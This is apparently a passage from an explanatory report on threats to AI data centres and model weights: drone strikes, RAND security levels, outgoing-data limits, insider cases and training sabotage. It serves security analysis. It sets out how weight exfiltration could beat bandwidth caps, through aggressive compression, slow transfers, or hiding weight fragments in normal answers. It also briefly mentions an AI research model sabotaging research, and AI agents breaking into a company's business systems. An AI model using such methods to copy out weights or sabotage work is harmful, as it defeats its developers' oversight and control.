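| *Bit2Watt* test, 2026 | Six GPUs | Distorted current in a small test system | None reported |

On this record, drones have done far more harm to data centres than attacks on their controls or power supply. A fire destroys equipment that the owner must replace. One industry source expected deliveries to Yandex to take up to six months, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). If an intruder switched off the chillers, automatic shutdown would probably save most of the servers, and staff could restart the site once they regained control.

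Hackers can attack a data centre from another continent in peacetime and may never be identified, whereas drones need to get within range, and using them openly is an act of war. A flaw in one popular controller could also expose many sites at once. TrendAI found products using Niagara, a common building-management system, in every large US metropolitan area it examined. States that have already hacked into power utilities might be able to cut a data centre's power without hacking the data centre itself, though its generators would keep it running for a while.

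A company that fears both drones and hackers needs an unalterable backup at a distant site. Such backups protect against ransomware, but a fire caused by a drone strike can destroy any kept in the same building as the original data.

The attackers in these strikes clearly wanted to cause damage rather than steal anything. But the strikes are little evidence of a shift in cyberattackers' aims, because the attackers were armed forces at war. There is also little sign that either side chose its targets for their AI work. Yandex's sites ran everyday services for millions of people, and the outages were highly visible.

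### Dispersal, spare capacity and legal protection

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the vulnerability of data centres to their size, fixed locations and closely linked systems. Most stand above ground and are hard to hide. The planned Stargate UAE campus, which Iran has threatened, was originally meant to cover ten square miles, though its backers are reportedly reviewing the plan. Computing is also concentrated in a few regions. TrendAI counts 152 data centres within 15 square miles in Ashburn, Virginia.

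Spreading computers over more sites limits what one strike can destroy. Yandex is moving computing for its cloud to new, independent sites in several Russian regions and has switched on backups by default for new virtual machines (ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026)). Dispersal suits storage and everyday services better than training, because long distances between machines can slow a training run unless engineers change the training method. Each extra site also needs guarding, land, cooling and a large power connection.

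Dispersal helps only if the surviving sites have room for the extra work. Suppose a company has six equal data centres:

- To survive the loss of one, it can use at most 5/6 of its capacity, or 83%.
- To survive the loss of three, as at Yandex, it can use at most 3/6, or 50%.

In the second case, the company would need a spare gigawatt of data centres for every gigawatt of work, which would cost $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Few companies would pay that to protect ordinary training, which can wait. Companies can reduce this cost by deciding in advance which work to stop, so that payments and medical services keep running while training pauses. Off-site copies of data and model weights cost much less than spare chips, and missing backups caused the permanent losses at Yandex.

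Operators could also strengthen buildings or install air defences, but protecting such large sites is expensive. The Insider reports that Russian companies expect higher cloud prices, partly because of the cost of defending data centres. War insurance has become more expensive in the Gulf. Operators could avoid some of these costs by building in safer countries, but customers may need their data kept nearby, and some safe places lack enough electricity.

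Legal protection would cost less, but it is hard to rely on. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, but a building loses that protection when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. One data centre can serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time, and an enemy cannot tell from outside whose programs are running. Governments could agree to give special status to sites that accept no military customers, but they would need a way to check this, armed forces would have to give up the convenience of commercial clouds, and the status would restrain only states that respect it.

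## Expert assessments of weight theft and training sabotage

Experts worry most about attackers stealing the weights of an AI company's unreleased model or sabotaging the training that produces one. Hardly any confirmed cases of either are public, so assessments rely on expert judgement, what states have done to other targets, and a few cases involving insiders.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

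Most discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. RAND included a method if attackers had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

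The researchers then defined five classes of attacker and scored how likely each was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. The scores run from 1 to 5 and summarise opinion, so they are not measured success rates. Eight methods appeared feasible only for the two strongest classes, which consist mainly of states. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection needed to stop it:

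| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second factor, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
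| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The levels are demanding because strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company could guard its main servers perfectly and still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen employees, which some considered unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore better read as a reasoned proposal than as a tested standard.

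### The levels companies have reached

Outsiders disagree about how secure the leading companies are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3, while *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Security may have improved between the two publications, but companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check either judgement.

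The companies' statements are hard to compare with the security levels. Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal its weights, according to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. "Most attackers" could describe SL2 or SL3, since few attackers have the skills of a state.

Google DeepMind's safety policy refers directly to RAND's security levels. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the policy recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that reach a first threshold in automating AI research. But the policy adopts each level's goals without RAND's list of measures, so two companies could claim the same level with very different protection.

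A group of security specialists is trying to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the weights in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that is itself cut off from the internet. It concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because companies cannot add these quickly. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but that does not mean either company has adopted the draft.

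### Limits on outgoing data

One defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre, which makes weights harder to steal because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only ten gigabytes can leave, nobody can steal more than that over the network, whatever software flaws they find. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

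Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the data centre can send out ten megabits per second:

- Size of the file: 8 trillion bits
- Outgoing limit: 10 million bits per second
- Time to copy it: 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

The limit could still allow a large text service. If each user receives ten pages a day, or about 240,000 bits, the connection can carry text for 3.6 million users. If each user also receives one 1.5-megabyte image a day, the connection can serve only about 70,000. A company could therefore keep the weights behind a strict limit and generate images on other servers.

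A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out the customers and probably attract attention. Using a small share is safer but slower, so the thief has a strong reason to shrink the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves can compress weights much further than companies normally do, because a thief can spend time and computing power repairing the model afterwards. They report 16-fold compression with little loss of quality, which would change the times as follows:

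| Share of the connection used | Full file | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 10% | 93 days | 6 days |
| 1% | 2.5 years | 58 days |

The compression result is less certain for the largest models, because Brown and colleagues tested accuracy on only two small models. The smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5% on a general knowledge test before compression and 54.9% after compression and repair. The other, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% even though it was compressed less, about sevenfold, but it received much less repair training. Larger models seemed easier to compress, but the team measured only how closely their compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the models worked.

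The reduction in size also depends on how the company stores its model. The 16-fold figure applies to weights stored at 16 bits each. Kimi K3's published file already uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to the same final size would make it about four times smaller. At ten megabits per second, the theft would take almost four days instead of two weeks.

Slow transfers are also less of an obstacle to a patient spy. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average, long enough to send out 42 terabytes at the full ten megabits per second. A cap on total data protects better than a cap on speed alone. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher who needs flexible access to weights, and at most 50 such accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to copy a terabyte, or two months if compression shrank the file tenfold.

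The limit works only if it covers every way data can leave and the intruder cannot switch it off, which is why RAND wants it in hardware at SL4. It does not stop an employee from leaving with a disk, or someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the second risk. Thieves might also hide pieces of the weights inside apparently normal answers, so some researchers propose checking that the model produced each answer.

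The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group more strongly for services that send mostly text than for services that produce video, where a thief can hide much more data in normal traffic.

### Insiders and intruders at AI companies

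In the clearest conviction for stealing AI secrets, a US jury found a former Google engineer guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers, not model weights, to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against an insider stealing documents, because a gigabyte of them would take only about 13 minutes to transfer at ten megabits per second.

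In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in an executive conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. Staff found the device plugged into the back of a television around 30 September, about two days after somebody installed it. Security staff later found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's identity card. The allegations are unproven, and the defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

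The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Although a recorder cannot capture a terabyte of weights, it can capture someone explaining how to train a better model. According to a later RAND study, such insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents.

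The same month, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in third-party administration and sales software. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that the weights, source code and users' conversations were not compromised. It also said it noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and blocked the access the same day.

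This case is a poor test of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because nothing published shows that the agents tried to reach them. Internal messages could still help a later attacker, for example by revealing who has access to what. Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident. Cathedral sells security, and Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security.

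In another case, in April 2026, outsiders used an unreleased model without copying it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that members of an online forum accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos using the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor. They located the model partly by using data stolen in a breach at another company. Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Unlike a thief with the weights, who can run the model indefinitely, a user with this kind of access can misuse it only until the company notices.

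RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The two were early models from Meta and Mistral, and both were leaked by people who had legitimately received copies. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that outside intruders have stolen a leading company's unreleased weights.

Such a theft may have happened without the public knowing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who wanted to use a model secretly would also have no reason to publish it. Brown and colleagues suggest hiding a mark in the weights that identifies where each copy came from. The mark survived further training in their tests, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The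 owner would also still have to find the stolen copy.

### The claim that China accounts for 58% of attacks

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that groups linked to China were behind 58% of state-sponsored attacks on the technology sector. SOFX's *China-Linked Hackers Driving Over 58% of State-Sponsored Tech Attacks* (2026) added that AI was the attackers' primary objective. The 58% figure comes from a report by the security company CrowdStrike and covers targeted intrusions against technology companies in general, not attacks on AI systems, from April 2025 to March 2026.

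Cybersecurity Dive cites the report's example of a South-East Asian company that provides services for Zimbra, an email program. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) lists AI as one of several likely reasons for the attacks, alongside other intellectual property and access to the victims' customers. CrowdStrike itself encouraged the narrower reading, that the attackers were after AI, by announcing the report under a headline about China stealing AI capabilities.

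The percentage also leaves out the most active state-backed group. TechInformed explains that CrowdStrike excluded Famous Chollima, North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities, because their numbers would have dominated the data. CrowdStrike's announcement attributes 47% of state-sponsored intrusions in the sector to this group. If both figures describe the same set of intrusions, adding the group back changes the ranking:

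| Country | Share without Famous Chollima | Estimated share with it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3% |

Excluding the group may be reasonable, since a fraudulent employee who mainly wants a salary differs from a spy who breaks in, but it determines which country comes first. The total may also be only 41 cases. The four published shares match 24, 9, 6 and 2 cases out of 41, although a larger total could produce the same percentages. If so few cases were counted, chance alone could move China's share by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

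CrowdStrike attributes 65% of hands-on intrusions against technology companies to financial motives. Its data is good evidence that Chinese groups spy on the technology sector, but does not measure how often they attack AI companies or try to steal weights.

### Sabotage of a training run

The best-known sabotage case also involves an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied that its commercial models were affected and said online claims of damage to a cluster of 8,000 chips were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for about $1.1 million.

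Anonymous posts accused the intern of altering shared training software, stopping colleagues' jobs at random and attending the meetings where those colleagues looked for the cause. ByteDance's statement did not confirm these details, but they are plausible because such sabotage resembles ordinary faults. Jobs also stop when a chip fails, and results also get worse when a programmer makes a mistake or a batch of data is faulty.

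Engineers also lack a correct result to compare with, because nobody knows in advance how good a new model will be, and two untampered runs of the same training produce different weights. Suppose untampered runs typically differ from their average score by half a point, and sabotage lowers the score by half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, engineers would need about 16 runs with the suspect software and 16 with a clean copy. If each run took 30 days on 1,000 chips, all 32 would cost about $65 million.

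In practice, engineers would test smaller models first, but a saboteur could write the change so that it affects only large runs. Looking for the cause usually takes fewer resources. Engineers can compare the software on each machine with an approved copy, or repeat a few minutes of training on separate machines from a saved state. Large differences after so short a time would be suspicious. Both checks require clean copies and logs that the saboteur cannot alter. Staff who restart a failed machine too quickly may erase the evidence, as happened at the Polish heating plant.

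RAND left sabotage out of its 2024 study, so a company could meet the study's security levels and still be poorly protected against sabotage. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which does cover sabotage, allows only tested and signed code to run where the weights are and requires two people to approve critical operations.

Attackers could also plant harmful examples in the training data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they acknowledge that current detection methods fail against skilled attackers. An AI model used for research could also sabotage that research. The draft treats this as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include specific defences.

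Nobody has publicly documented an outside intruder corrupting a leading company's training run. Such an attack would be even harder to recognise than a theft, since the company might abandon a disappointing model without suspecting sabotage.

### Whether strong protection is worth its cost

The main argument for expensive security is that a company cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. It can replace a stolen password, but a thief with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards or monitoring. Training a model also costs far more than using it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens. Thiergart and colleagues add that a model able to automate AI research would be exceptionally valuable to a rival state.

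Sceptics can reply that stolen weights quickly lose their value. If companies release similarly capable models for free a few months later, the thief has only a brief advantage. This is a good argument against spending heavily to protect a model that others will soon match. It does not apply to sabotage, and it is weaker for a model that helps build its successor, because a few months' use could put the thief permanently ahead.

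Delay is a more serious objection. Keeping each set of weights in one building, as the SL5 draft requires, could prevent companies from training a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and mention carrying updates between sites on encrypted disks once a day. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful competitors would overtake it. Google DeepMind likewise says the whole field would have to adopt SL4 for models that automate AI research.

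Strict security also makes a company less open. Fewer researchers, including those looking for dangerous behaviour, could study the weights directly, and intensive vetting might exclude talented people because of their nationality or family ties. RAND says that companies should base the decision to publish a model on its risks, and that guarding individual copies becomes pointless after publication.

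Companies can start with measures that hardly slow research, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and requiring two people to approve each new copy. The SL5 group recommends preparing the buildings and hardware early so that a company could switch to full protection within six months. A spy already inside the network could copy the weights during those six months, so the company would have to decide to switch well before it trained the model it most wanted to protect.
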